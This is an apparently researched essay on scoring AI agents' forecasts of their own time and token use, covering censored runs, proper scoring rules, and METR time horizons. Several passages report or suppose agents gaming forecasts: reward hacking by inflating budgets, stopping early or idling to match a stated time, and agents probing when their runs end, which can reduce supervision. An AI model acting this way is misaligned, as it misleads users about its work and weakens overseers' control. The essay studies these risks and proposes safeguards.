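| One model call, before it starts | 89.8% | 549 | 73.0% | 638 |
| One model call, while it is running | 92.8% | 576 | 75.2% | 732 |
| Rest of the task, after a completed call | 91.2% | 574,000 | 77.0% | 942,000 |

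The intervals agents predicted before starting a task were less than half as wide as TokenCast's (354,000 tokens against 753,000), but they missed by so much that the agents' score was more than twice as bad. Subtracting the width from the score and dividing by 20 gives the average distance between the actual value and the interval, counting hits as zero. This distance was about 149,000 tokens for the agents and 40,000 for TokenCast.

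These results help answer the question BAGEN left open. The agents had a definite target of 90% but reached only 53% before the run started, so a vague request can't explain their overconfidence at that stage. They did better once they had seen part of the run.

The comparison is not quite fair to the agents because only TokenCast's intervals were corrected on held-out tasks. Someone with records of an agent's earlier intervals could widen the new ones in the same way, which would raise coverage and probably improve the score. TokenCast's coverage also fell eight points short of its target for predictions made before a task started, possibly because it widens both ends of every interval by the same number of tokens, which is a proportionally larger change for a small task than for a large one. Widening by a factor might suit such skewed data better.

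### Objections to scoring distributions

These scores are hard to explain, which is the most common objection to them. Anyone can understand "off by a factor of three", but an interval score of 1,548,000 tokens means little on its own. An evaluator can therefore publish the score's components (coverage, average width and the average distance of outcomes outside the interval) and use the combined score only to rank forecasters. The CRPS is easier to explain than the interval score, since a reader can treat it as an absolute error that also rewards forecasters for stating their uncertainty accurately.

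A more serious objection is that the scores depend on numbers the agent may not be able to give. A person who can guess a duration fairly well may have no idea what a 95th percentile is, and an agent's poor interval could likewise reflect confusion about percentiles rather than ignorance of the task. This distinction matters to a researcher, though not to a user who relies on the stated interval. A researcher can avoid the problem by building the interval from the agent's past errors, so that the agent only has to give a single estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's time estimates were typically three times too high, and its log-ratio errors had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If Sol estimates 60 minutes and these errors follow a bell curve, the corrected median is 20 minutes and the 90% interval runs from about 3 to 144 minutes. However, this method gives every task an interval with the same ratio between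 its ends, even if Sol could tell which tasks are unpredictable.

The scores can also depend heavily on a few extreme runs. For a perfect 90% interval on the 60-minute task, the 5% of runs above the upper end contribute 40% of the average interval score in minutes. They contribute only 10% on the log scale, which is another reason to prefer that scale for comparing forecasters. Bosse and colleagues removed a small number of clearly erroneous forecasts, less than 0.2% for each model, because they had too much influence on the averages, but said that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. Evaluations of agents should usually keep them too, because a user would want the score to count failures such as an interval of 5 to 10 minutes for a run that took nine hours.

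## Unfinished and failed runs

Evaluators have to let a run finish to score a prediction against its actual duration or effort, but to save money they often stop runs at a maximum time, number of steps or number of tokens. Lin and colleagues, for example, allowed 2,500 tokens for a Sokoban puzzle, 3,500 for a search question and 160 turns for a software bug. A run that hits such a cap is censored, meaning that the evaluator knows only a lower limit on its full duration or effort. If a 120-minute cap stops an agent that is still working, the evaluator knows only that the agent needed more than 120 minutes.

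### The 60-minute task with a cap

Suppose an evaluator caps the 60-minute task (lognormal, σ = 1) at 120 minutes. About 24% of runs hit the cap. The table shows how the recorded durations, in minutes, over very many runs change with how the evaluator treats the capped runs.

| Treatment of the capped runs | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let them finish | 60 | 60 | 99 |
| Drop them | 44 | 40 | 50 |
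| Record them as 120 minutes | 60 | 52 | 67 |

Dropping the capped runs removes only long ones, so a correct forecast of 60 minutes looks 36% too high compared with the observed median and 51% too high compared with the geometric mean. A forecast of 44 minutes looks unbiased compared with the median. Dropped runs can't explain why agents mostly overestimated their time in AgentTime, because the researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits.

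Recording the cap as the actual value leaves the median correct, because the capped runs belong in the upper half. Every other percentile up to about the 75th is also correct. But the two means are too low, so a correct forecast has an average log-ratio error of about +16%. A shorter cap would make the median wrong too. With a cap of 45 minutes, 61% of runs would hit it and the recorded median would be 45 minutes.

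Recording the cap as the run's duration can also penalize high estimates that are correct. If an agent estimates 300 minutes and the cap stops it at 120, the recorded error is 180 minutes, even if the run would have taken exactly 300. The evaluator can fix this by capping the estimate at 120 as well, which makes the error zero.

### Scores that allow for the cap

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) turns this fix into a general rule. The evaluator applies the cap to both the forecast and the run, then uses an ordinary score. The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics for the time until an event, such as a patient's death, when some studies end before the event happens.

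In the table, c is the cap, f is the forecast's density, and F(t) is the forecast probability of finishing by time t. The forecast's quantile at level τ is q, and any q above c is treated as c.

| Score | Run finishes after y minutes | Cap stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −ln f(y) | −ln(1 − F(c)) |
| CRPS | ∫ F(t)² dt from 0 to y, plus ∫ (1 − F(t))² dt from y to c | ∫ F(t)² dt from 0 to c |
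| Quantile loss | the usual loss | 2τ · (c − q) |

The log score in this form is the negative censored log-likelihood. For a stopped run, the penalty is the negative log of the probability that the forecast gave to exceeding the cap. A forecast that matches the true distribution of the 60-minute task gives this a probability of 24.4%, so the penalty is −ln 0.244, or 1.41. A forecast with a median of 40 minutes and σ = 0.5 gives it only 1.4%, so the penalty is 4.27.

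The capped CRPS is the ordinary CRPS with the integral ending at c. For a single-number estimate, it equals the absolute error after capping both the estimate and the actual value at c.

If the evaluator fixes the cap in advance, all three scores reward honest forecasts without any further assumption, but only up to the cap. With a 120-minute cap, a forecast that 24% of runs will take more than 120 minutes gets the same score whether it puts those runs at three hours or three weeks. The 90th percentile of the 60-minute task is 216 minutes, so under that cap every answer of 120 minutes or more gets the same score. An evaluator who wants to score 90th percentiles therefore needs a cap that at least 90% of runs stay under. An evaluator can't test forecasts of the mean if the cap stops any runs, because the mean depends on how long the longest runs take.

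Caps can differ between runs if the evaluator knows each one and if, given what the forecaster knew about the task, the time at which a run would be stopped is unrelated to how long it would have taken to finish. A person who stops runs that look stuck violates the second condition. So does a token cap when the forecast is in minutes, because an agent that generates tokens quickly hits the cap sooner and would probably also have finished sooner. When the cap is in tokens, scoring forecasts in tokens is safer.

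Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know when a finished run would have been stopped, for example when servers fail at random. The evaluator can then use inverse probability of censoring weighting, which *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes as a standard way to adapt scores to censored data. This method gives extra weight to runs whose outcomes are known, to make up for similar runs that were cut off. If server failures cut off half of the runs that need two hours, each two-hour run that finishes counts twice.

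Whether the weighted scores are proper depends on the weights. Yanagisawa (2023) reports in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* that the popular weighted version of the Brier score (the squared error of a stated probability) is not proper. Jonkers and colleagues derive the same score from their rule and show that it is proper if the weights come from the true distribution of stopping times for that kind of task. The disagreement matters little for agents with a fixed cap, because every weight before the cap is 1.

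Yanagisawa also proves that several other censored scores are proper, including a version of quantile loss, but their weights depend on the true distribution of durations, which nobody knows. If the weights are calculated from the forecast instead, a wrong forecast can score better than the true distribution. Jonkers and colleagues simulated four patterns of censoring and compared the true distribution with four wrong forecasts in each. Under one score with weights taken from the forecast, the true distribution ranked second in two patterns and last in another. It ranked first every time under their own scores, whose weights did not depend on the forecast.

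### Lessons from algorithm runtimes

Computer scientists have predicted the runtimes of algorithms since at least the mid-1990s, and they face the same problem. A program that checks whether a logical formula can be true may need milliseconds for one formula and weeks for another of the same size. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) predict the logarithm of the runtime because runtimes vary so much. They note that researchers usually stop long runs at a time limit and treat them as if they had finished at that limit.

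They tested the alternatives on nine data sets by capping run times in the training data at artificially low values, so they still knew how long many of the capped runs had taken. With the same cap for every run, models trained without the capped runs consistently underestimated run times. Models trained with the cap recorded as the actual run time predicted well up to the cap but not above it. But when each problem had its own cap, recording the cap often gave worse predictions than dropping the capped runs.

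An older method from Schmee and Hahn did better in both cases. It fits a model, replaces each capped run with the model's average prediction for runs longer than the cap, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. On the 60-minute task, a correct model of log durations would replace each capped run with 217 minutes, which restores the geometric mean to exactly 60. With a single cap, the predictions were unbiased up to about twice the cap. But replacing many different runs with nearly the same number hides their variation, and the models often became overconfident.

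This method is for training a model. If an evaluator used a forecaster's own model to fill in the missing durations, the forecast would again influence its own score. The censored log-likelihood also works for training and doesn't require filling in missing durations. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) explains how it applies to runtimes and credits Gagliolo and Schmidhuber with introducing this approach to the field in 2006.

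Researchers who choose between algorithms often use another convention, PAR10. In *Run2Survive*, Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020) define it as the runtime if the algorithm finishes and ten times the cap if it doesn't. More than 70% of the runtimes were censored in some of the standard data sets they used, so the multiplier can affect the score more than the observed runtimes do.

PAR10 counts each timeout as ten times the cap. Suppose the cap is 120 minutes. One agent always takes 100 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes on 80% of its runs and times out on the rest. If each timeout counts as 120 minutes, the second agent averages 40 minutes and looks much better. Under PAR10, each timeout counts as 1,200 minutes, so the second agent averages 256 minutes and the first still averages 100. This may be the right ranking for someone who needs every task finished. The factor of ten is a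 convention, and *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) allows any penalty that depends on the cap.

PAR10 is unsuitable for judging estimates of duration. On the 60-minute task, the capped runs would have taken about 250 minutes on average, but PAR10 records them as 1,200. This raises the mean from 99 minutes to 330, so a forecaster would minimize expected squared error by predicting 330. Predicting 91 minutes would minimize expected squared log-ratio error, and predicting the true median of 60 would still minimize expected absolute error. Squared error with PAR10 is consistent for the average PAR10, so it is a sound choice only if the evaluator asked for a prediction of that average.

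### Success and stopping

An agent can also fail without hitting a cap, by giving up or submitting a wrong answer. "How long will it take?" could mean the time until the agent succeeds or the time until it stops. Neither time gives the probability that the agent succeeds.

The time a model runs before stopping can differ greatly from the time it would need to finish the task correctly. In a study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped rebuilding a program after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the program's complexity, and its average score was 82%. An estimate of 90 minutes would be about three times Sol's usual run time, but it might be less than the time Sol would need to get everything right.

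Scoring only successful runs can make the question clearer, but it changes which tasks count. An early analysis of AgentTime repeated its comparison on the 260 of 470 runs that scored at least 95%. Sol typically overestimated by a factor of 9.9 on its successful runs and about seven on all its runs. If both figures are geometric means, the factor on its other runs was about four. The difference probably arose because agents succeeded more often on short tasks, which they overestimated most.

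Lin and colleagues scored all runs on whether the model gave an interval or answered "impossible", but they scored the intervals themselves only on successful runs, so each model's intervals were scored on a different set of tasks. In Sokoban, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72 of 128 puzzles (56%), while Qwen3 solved nine. Successful runs also tend to be short, so estimates look higher compared with them than they would compared with what all the tasks required. The agents' intervals were mostly too low even against these short runs, so the true shortfall may be larger.

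On runs that eventually failed, the agents still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the resources. Even so, stopping each run the first time the agent answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A yes-or-no answer is a crude forecast, because an agent with a 45% chance of success and one with a 5% chance may both answer "impossible".

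### Two forecasts instead of one

It is better to ask for two numbers: the probability p that the agent will succeed within the cap, and its duration x if it does. With s = 1 for a success and s = 0 for a failure, the two scores are

- (p − s)², the Brier score, averaged over all runs
- an ordinary error measure for x and y, such as absolute log-ratio error, averaged over the successful runs

If the forecast doesn't affect the run, the best p is the true probability of success within the cap, and the best x is the true median duration of successful runs. The second score needs no correction for censoring because the duration of a success within the cap is always known. If every run of the 60-minute task would eventually succeed, the best forecast with a 120-minute cap is p = 76% and x = 44 minutes. The 44-minute answer is correct here as long as the request mentions the cap. Dropping the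 capped runs favors the same answer even when the request asks how long the task takes without a cap.

*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) used a similar split to predict how long programs would take to solve logical formulas. It estimated the probability that a formula could be true, then combined one runtime model for formulas that could be true with another for formulas that couldn't. This was more accurate than a single model. However, the paper excluded every formula that none of the seven programs solved within 20 minutes, about a third of the collection, so the reported accuracy does not cover the hardest problems.

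Agents can estimate their probability of success, but their estimates are not yet reliable. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short coding tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. In another experiment, ten models tried to fix software bugs and updated their estimates after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

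The Brier score penalises both overconfidence and poor discrimination, which Barkan and colleagues measured separately. An agent that always states 90% but succeeds 60% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.33. If it always stated 60%, it would score 0.24. The score would fall further if the agent also gave lower probabilities to the tasks it went on to fail.

An evaluator who needs a single score can ask for the probability that the agent succeeds by each of several times, such as 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and average the Brier scores. Averaging over all times up to the cap gives the capped CRPS divided by the cap. An agent that submits a wrong answer after 20 minutes counts as not having succeeded at any of these times. It would be wrong to treat that run as censored at 20 minutes, because that would imply the agent might have succeeded later.

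The two forecasts leave out the time that failed runs take. Suppose every run of the 60-minute task that reaches the cap counts as a failure, and the agent then starts again from scratch. Successful runs average 50 minutes, but each success takes about 88 minutes once the failed attempts are included. A budget therefore also needs a forecast of the average duration of a failed run, especially for agents that may give up well before the cap.

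The split also depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold for success. With AgentTime's threshold of 95%, a run that scores 94% counts as a failure, so the second score leaves out its duration. Duration errors are hard to compare between agents that solved different tasks. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to tasks that both agents solved, but this removes many of the hardest tasks, where a good estimate would often be most useful.

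## When the agent can change the outcome it predicts

Developers can use an error measure to choose between agents or to train them, as well as to judge finished runs. The measure then influences how later agents predict, and possibly how they work. A poor measure could teach agents to underestimate if four things are true:

- the measure favours low estimates
- developers select or train agents on it
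- agents can learn to exploit that preference
- the habit carries over from training to ordinary use

The preference for low estimates follows mathematically from the definition of MRE. If an agent's reward is minus the MRE, it maximizes its expected reward by predicting 22 minutes for the 60-minute task, even if it knows that the median is 60.

It is mostly conjecture that developers train agents on MRE, since the known examples use related formulas. Lin and colleagues used a reward that divided the width of an interval by the actual token use, which favours narrow intervals but hardly favours low ones. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to announce a token budget for a maths problem and then write a solution of about that length. Their reward divided the gap between budget and length by the budget, as MER does. It is easier to imagine developers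 selecting agents by MRE, because percentage error is still common in machine learning.

SelfBudgeter also provides the best evidence that a model can learn a bias from its reward, although the bias was upward. The reward for a correct solution was highest when its length was (1 − α) times the budget, where α is a tolerance. With α = 0.5, a model that writes a correct 1,000-token solution gets 0.75 for announcing 1,000 tokens and 1.00 for announcing 2,000. A penalty applied only if the budget exceeded the length of the original model's own correct solution, which was often long. After the model learned to match its budget to the length of its solutions, it began to inflate the budget. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward in a way its designers did not intend. They then reduced α from 6 to 0.1 during training. By the formula above, the reward at the final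 setting is still highest for a budget about 11% greater than the solution's length.

In a cruder case, Lin and colleagues started reinforcement learning without first showing the model example intervals, and it ended up answering "impossible" to everything. On their balanced test set, that answer earns an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the untrained model.

But models don't always learn what a reward favours. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes several rewards for keeping a model's reasoning to a token budget given in the prompt. Only one got the model to keep to the budget consistently, and it used a tolerance that the researchers gradually narrowed from 600 tokens to 100. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether training on MRE would produce low estimates.

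The evidence that a habit of answering low would carry over to new tasks is even weaker. When Lin and colleagues trained models to predict token use on one kind of task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. The researchers conclude that the output format transfers but that budget estimation is largely specific to the task. A habit of answering low might transfer better than a skill because it requires no knowledge of the new task, but this is a guess.

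The argument describes a plausible risk, but it doesn't explain why current agents underestimate how many tokens they will use. Nothing suggests that anyone trained them on MRE, and they often overestimate how long they will take. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one to minimise MRE and the other to minimise absolute log-ratio error. If the argument is right, the first copy should give lower estimates than the second, even on new tasks.

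### Making a forecast come true

An agent that estimates 22 minutes for its own work can stop after 22 minutes, or finish early and wait, which an outside forecaster can't do. If it could always finish at exactly the time it chose, its error would be zero under every measure, whatever its estimate. Other parts of the reward would then determine the estimate. For example, a penalty for using tokens would push it down.

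Some agents already have much control over how long they work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. Astra was evidently much better at meeting a requested time than at forecasting how long it would take without one. It typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts missed by a factor of 2.9.

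Agents that finished on time had not always worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished a practical task on time. In 11 of them, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it re-checked earlier work, which may have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept. On one exam question, Fable 5.1 had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

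Stopping early can do more damage. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. But nearly two thirds of tasks got the same score at the shortest and longest times requested, even though the longest was usually 16 times the shortest.

These agents were following a user's instruction, so the results show what agents can do, not that they adjust their work to match their own forecasts. The experiment on rebuilding programs provides some evidence that they don't. Claude Opus 4.8 gave its nearly constant estimates in the same session as the work, yet its runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes. The later experiments with separate sessions also used different models, so they can't isolate the effect of asking for an estimate. An evaluator could isolate it by requesting an estimate before a random half of an agent's runs and comparing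 the durations and quality of the two halves.

Psychologists have found in several settings that asking people to predict whether they will do something can make them act as they predicted when they would otherwise have acted differently. This research is about whether people do something rather than how long they spend on it, so it supports the concern about durations only indirectly.

### Why a proper score can fail

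Whether a scoring rule is proper depends on how it scores different forecasts against the same distribution of actual values, but an agent predicting its own work can change that distribution.

Suppose an agent has two options for the 60-minute task. It can state the true distribution of durations and work until it finishes, which gives an average CRPS of about 51 minutes. Or it can predict 20 minutes, stop at exactly 20 minutes and hand in whatever it has, which gives a perfect CRPS of zero. Both forecasts are honest, but the agent scores better by doing the more predictable work, even if that work is useless.

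Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied a similar situation in which a crowdsourcing worker predicts their own future actions. They proved that a strictly proper scoring rule is needed to get truthful predictions, and that the worker's best prediction is self-fulfilling, provided that the worker is right about outside events. This makes sense because a worker who chooses both the forecast and the action can always improve a false forecast by replacing it with what they plan to do. However, the evaluator learns only what the worker will do when paid under that rule, which may differ from what they would have done without it.

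The forecast with the best expected score can also differ from the true probability. This can happen when the forecast itself changes the outcome in a way the agent doesn't separately choose, for example by influencing a user who reads it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this by letting the true probability move partway towards the forecast. Suppose an agent states the probability that it will finish within an hour, and users give it more help when that forecast is high. If it states 60%, the true probability is 60%, and each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast raises the true probability by five.

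| Stated probability | True probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only the 60% forecast is accurate, but the agent scores best by claiming certainty. Doing so makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the Brier score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) developed a general theory of such cases in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A performative prediction is one that can influence its own outcome. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, as the 60% forecast does. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point, yet another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts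 affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, their bound implies that the error is at most half the rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast. In the example above, the rate is one half, so the error can be at most 25 percentage points, and it is 20. With a rate of one tenth, the error would be at most five points, so a forecast that barely affects the run is not a serious problem.

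For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that a special scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the prediction's influence on the outcome has a known limit. The rule is impractical because it penalizes a small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. This applies even to a duration forecast that only sorts runs into short, medium and long.

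In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated situations, the best forecast under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities (the straight-line distance between the two lists of five probabilities). In these toy models, the outcome probabilities depended linearly on the forecast, so the result is only a rough guide to how large the errors might be for agents.

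Oesterheld and colleagues' remedy is to hold the outcome distribution fixed while improving the forecast. A developer would collect outcomes under the current forecasts, train the forecaster to predict those outcomes, and repeat. Under suitable conditions the process converges on a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcomes it produces. But if an agent paces itself to match its forecast, 20 minutes and two hours could both be fixed points, and the one training reaches would depend on where it began.

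### Safeguards for self-prediction

The simplest safeguard is to ask for the estimate in a separate session, so that the agent doesn't have it while working. This requires an extra session for each task, and the estimate can't draw on what the agent would learn from its first few steps. The safeguard can also fail in training, because both sessions use the same model. If a developer rewards that model for accurate forecasts, it could learn to predict 15 minutes in one session and stop after 15 minutes in the other.

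Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs, which let them collect forecasts at every stage without changing what happened next. Ouyang and colleagues similarly told agents to forecast from the record without continuing the task. Each forecast requires an extra model call. Long runs also produce many closely related forecasts, so Lin and colleagues limited each model to 512 forecasts on software bugs. Replay can't show whether an agent would use its forecast well, for example by changing its plan when money is running out.

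An evaluator can also score each forecast against several runs by copies of the agent that haven't seen it. The forecast then can't influence those outcomes, so an ordinary proper score works again. But repeated runs are expensive. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the cost of model use for their runs without a requested time at about $10,000, for three agents and one run per task, so four runs per task would cost about $40,000. In training, developers should use the forecasting score to reward only the forecast, not the copies' work. Otherwise the copies could still learn to work more predictably. Even then, the test measures runs without a forecast, while in ordinary use the agent may remember the forecast it gave the user.

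None of these methods detects an agent that has learned to hand in poor work on schedule. To detect one, the evaluator has to score quality together with time. In the two-option example, if each minute of CRPS subtracts one point, finishing the task properly has to earn at least 51 points more than stopping at 20 minutes, or the agent will score higher by stopping.

Including quality in the reward doesn't guarantee high quality. Li and colleagues rewarded every correct answer more than every wrong one. Yet a model trained with a fixed, fairly tight tolerance had an accuracy of 73% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 78% for a model trained with a gradually narrowing tolerance. On a much harder set, their accuracies were 10% and 21%. The model trained with the fixed tolerance wrote less than half as much as the other on both sets, and Li and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy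 to excessive shortening.

Quality scores also don't reflect wasted time, because an agent that sleeps after finishing the work doesn't make the result worse. An evaluator can penalize the time used and check transcripts for waiting, but useless re-checking is hard to distinguish from useful re-checking. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied a broader version of the problem, in which a company's prediction market on a product launch could reward employees for sabotaging the launch. They identified all the proper scoring rules that don't encourage such actions, but found that these rules can require overpaying the forecasters.

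Separate sessions are probably enough for comparing finished agents if nobody has trained them on their forecasting scores. For training, it seems safer to both use runs by copies that never saw the forecast and reward quality separately.

### Who bears the cost of errors

Low estimates mainly harm people who commit to a budget or schedule before the run starts. Bai and colleagues suggest that users could compare agents by expected cost, but an agent that underestimates its cost would look cheap and then exceed the budget. The user must then pay more or abandon a half-finished task. A scheduler that relies on low estimates books jobs too close together, so one overrun can delay every job behind it.

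Low estimates can also reduce supervision. Someone who expects a run to take ten minutes may approve it without arranging for anyone to check on it, and the agent may then act unsupervised for hours. Making agents better at controlling how long they take wouldn't necessarily solve this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call that ability dual-use and mention a public investigation of agents that tried to find out when their runs would end; these agents are believed to be from OpenAI's internal runs. They add that stopping early or sleeping is not in itself evidence that an agent is evading monitoring.

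If an agent meets its low estimates by stopping early, its forecasts look accurate because there is no overrun. The harm falls on whoever relies on the unfinished work.

High estimates can lead people to turn down useful work. A user who hears that a job will take 90 minutes may not start it, even if the agent would finish in 20, and the mistake goes unrecorded because there is no run to compare with the estimate. Stopping a run because of a pessimistic forecast can also lose useful work, but an evaluator can measure that loss by replay. In Lin and colleagues' study, the models answered "impossible" in 2.2% to 6.6% of the forecasts they made partway through runs that went on to succeed.

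High estimates can also hide wasted time. If a user has approved an hour and the agent finishes the work in 15 minutes, it can spend the other 45 re-checking or sleeping. A user who saw only the estimate and the finishing time would think the agent had planned its work well. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Astra the longest requests, it worked about 12 times as long as on the shortest but scored higher on only 23% of tasks.

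## Estimates of human task time in capability and productivity studies

A model that estimates how long a task would take a person can't make its estimate accurate by working faster or slower. But researchers use human task times to calculate measures such as AI capability and time savings, so a biased estimate can make those measures wrong too.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known example is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR has the model attempt each task several times and fits this curve to the results:

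P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time and equals 50% when t = h. The same curve gives the 80% horizon. For example, if h = 10 hours and β = 0.86, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

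In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon, at about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later reported that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR's newest results were published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

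For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times that skilled contractors needed. In the original study, METR had measured times for 148 of 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. The estimates matter more for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of these. The November update added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covers some benchmarks that have only estimated durations.

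Even the measured times may be biased. On the longer tasks in the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR averages only the successful ones. This could make t too low, just as dropping capped runs does, if the people who failed would have needed longer. But contractors start without the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so METR thinks its durations are probably too high for such an expert.

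### What biased durations do to the horizon

If every duration is too low by the same factor k, the reported horizon is also too low by k. The curve depends only on the ratio of task duration t to horizon h, so dividing both by k leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and the best fit to the shortened durations has a horizon of h / k. If k = 2, METR would report a 12-hour horizon as six hours. The doubling time would stay the same, but models would appear to reach each horizon one doubling time later than they did.

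Suppose an evaluator has language models estimate human times and chooses the model with the lowest MMRE on tasks with known times. This is a hypothetical calculation, not METR's procedure. If human times are lognormal with σ = 0.7, given what the estimator knows, the estimate with the lowest expected MRE is the median times e^(−0.49), or about 61% of the median. A model that always gave this estimate would have an MMRE of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for one that reported the true median. The evaluator would choose the first model and report a 12-hour horizon as about 7.4 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress would appear about two and a half months behind its true level.

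Choosing among a few models would rarely produce the full bias, because perhaps none of them gives exactly the MRE optimum. But the bias could also be larger. In a March note, METR (2026) compared researchers' estimates with measured times and found that the errors had a log-sd of 1.05, so about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. If a model's uncertainty were that large, the MRE optimum would be a third of the median.

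The bias would also affect the trend if only the long tasks had low estimates. Older models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks with measured times, so they would hardly change, while the newest models' horizons would shrink and progress would look slower. Compression has a similar effect. If estimates rose only fivefold for each tenfold increase in the true time, with no other error, a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like about five months.

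The human times for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that Bai and colleagues used, are annotators' estimates. For the easiest bugs, these estimates were lower than the times METR's contractors took. This may have made the time horizons of weaker models look too short and growth look too fast. The doubling time was about 70 days on these bugs, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, and METR suggests the annotations as a possible reason.

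Errors in the task durations are more likely to make METR's current horizons too long than too short. When estimates are noisy, the highest ones are more likely to be too high. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the durations, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

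Whose time is counted can matter more than any of these errors. When METR tested tasks from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held for every task, a horizon in maintainers' time would be 5 to 18 times shorter than one in contractors' time. Both would be correct, but METR found that agents' success fitted the contractors' times better.

Even if human task times were measured perfectly, they would be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes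 to five hours. Fithian's more flexible curves also predicted held-out data better under several proper scoring rules.

### Claude's estimates of human time

Measuring how long people take to do tasks is expensive, so researchers have good reason to use a model's estimates instead. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long a professional would need for the work in each of 100,000 conversations.

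To check the accuracy of such estimates, Anthropic used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had estimated each task and recorded how long it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
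| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as "only slightly worse" than the developers'. That is fair for the rank correlation, but the gap is much larger on the log scale. The developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of actual time, and Claude's for about 21% (the squared correlations). Claude's result is still impressive given how little information it had.

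Anthropic adds that Claude tended to overestimate task times. Claude also compressed their range, estimating short tasks too high and long ones too low. Even good estimates are somewhat compressed. With a log correlation of 0.46, estimates shrunk to minimize error would be only about 1.6 times as long for a task that takes ten times as long.

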